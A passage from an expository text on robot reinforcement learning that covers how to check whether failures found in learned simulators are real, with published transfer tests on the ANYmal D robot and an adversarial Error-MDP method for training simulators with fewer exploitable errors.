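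When a failure appears in more than one simulator, that is stronger evidence of a real failure if the simulators have little in common. Two programs that use the same contact model may share its faults. A simpler check is to rerun the failing case in the original simulator with shorter time steps. If the failure disappears, numerical error probably caused it.

A hardware test avoids the faults of simulators but usually allows only a few trials. If the policy fails half the time in the simulator and the real failure rate is the same, the probability of ten hardware trials without a failure is only 0.1%. Ten successes would therefore mean that the simulator's rate is almost certainly too high. If the policy fails 5% of the time in the simulator, the same calculation gives a probability of 60%, so ten successes are only weak evidence that the simulator's rate is wrong. As with random samples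 of environments, it takes 59 trials without a failure to bring that probability below 5%. These calculations assume that the hardware reproduces the conditions that caused the failure, such as the same low friction.

### Published transfer tests

Singh audited neural-network simulators that predict the next state of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. To test transfer, Singh trained policies inside 33 of them, then ran the policies in a hand-built MuJoCo model of the robot. In MuJoCo, the robot fell or stood still under the policies from every simulator that Singh trained from scratch. Many of the simulators had learned from a recording in which the robot never fell.

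More accurate predictions did not guarantee better policies. Singh started with a released simulator that had produced policies that walked, and briefly trained 18 copies of it further on data from the MuJoCo model. All 18 copies predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed.

A different check worked better, although Singh treats it as a secondary result. Running the released walking policy in each simulator ranked the simulators well by the quality of the policies they produced. A searcher can run a similar check on the worst environment found. If a policy known to walk on similar real ground also falls in that environment, the simulator may be at fault.

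Singh used no hardware, so some of the falls in MuJoCo could themselves be artefacts. In *WorldGym*, Yang reports that success rates in the simulator correlate highly with success rates on real robots. The simulator is a model that generates video of the results of a robot's actions, and a second model judges from the video whether the task succeeded.

Simulated and real success rates can be highly correlated without being close. For example, simulated rates of 20%, 40% and 60% correlate perfectly with real rates of 50%, 70% and 90%. The correlation is also calculated across policies, so it tests whether the simulator can identify the better policy, not the environment in which a given policy does worst.

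### Training a simulator against policies that exploit it

Dann and colleagues try to build simulators with fewer exploitable errors. They reverse the search, looking for the policy whose value a given simulator predicts worst. Training then adjusts the simulator M̂ to make even this largest error small:

min over M̂ of max over π of |V(M, π) − V(M̂, π)|,

where M is the real environment.

Trying every policy is impossible, so the inner search is recast as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem called the Error-MDP. It has the same states, actions and transitions as the real environment, but the reward at each step is the simulator's one-step error, defined as the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions. A policy earns a high return by repeatedly visiting states where the simulator predicts badly.

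The argument starts from the equation used above for the simulation lemma. Applying it again at each later step shows that the total error in a policy's value is the discounted sum of the effects of one-step errors along its real path. If the value changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, each effect is at most L times the one-step error. This gives

largest error in value ≤ γL × (best achievable return in the Error-MDP).

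Dann and colleagues prove only this upper bound, although they call the two problems equivalent. The policy with the highest return in the Error-MDP may not be the one whose value the simulator gets most wrong. For example, a robot could earn a high return there by watching a flickering television that the simulator can't predict, although the picture has no effect on its task. Another policy might meet only one error, when it crosses a bridge that is solid in the simulator but collapses in reality, and that error would ruin the rest of the episode.

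Their practical algorithm reduces this problem by also rewarding the policy for doing its normal task. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and record the transitions.
2. Train a neural network, the critic, to score real next states higher than predicted ones. The difference in scores estimates the one-step error.
3. Update the simulator to reduce this difference.
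4. Update the policy to earn more task reward and find larger errors.

In one experiment, five simulated control tasks had regions, rare in the initial data, where the dynamics changed suddenly, such as when a foot hit the ground. The method reduced prediction error in these regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. For a pendulum, the error in these regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, while the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The ordinary simulator learned only from the initial data, whereas the new method could collect more, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the training objective and the extra data.

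Dann and colleagues also gave both methods a million steps in the real environment, represented by MuJoCo. The ordinary method collected its data with a policy trained only to maximize task reward. They then trained new policies entirely inside the learned simulators. Policies trained in the new method's simulators performed close to the optimum in all four tasks, while those trained in the ordinary method's simulators failed in three. The new method's final simulator was a separate model trained on the collected data with an ordinary prediction objective, so the improvement seems to come mainly from which data the method collected.

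The method needs real transitions from the states its policy visits, so it can't remove faults from a simulator when the real environment is unavailable. A searcher with a slow, accurate simulator could use that simulator in place of the real environment to find and correct errors in a faster one. Any faults in the accurate simulator would carry over to the fast one.
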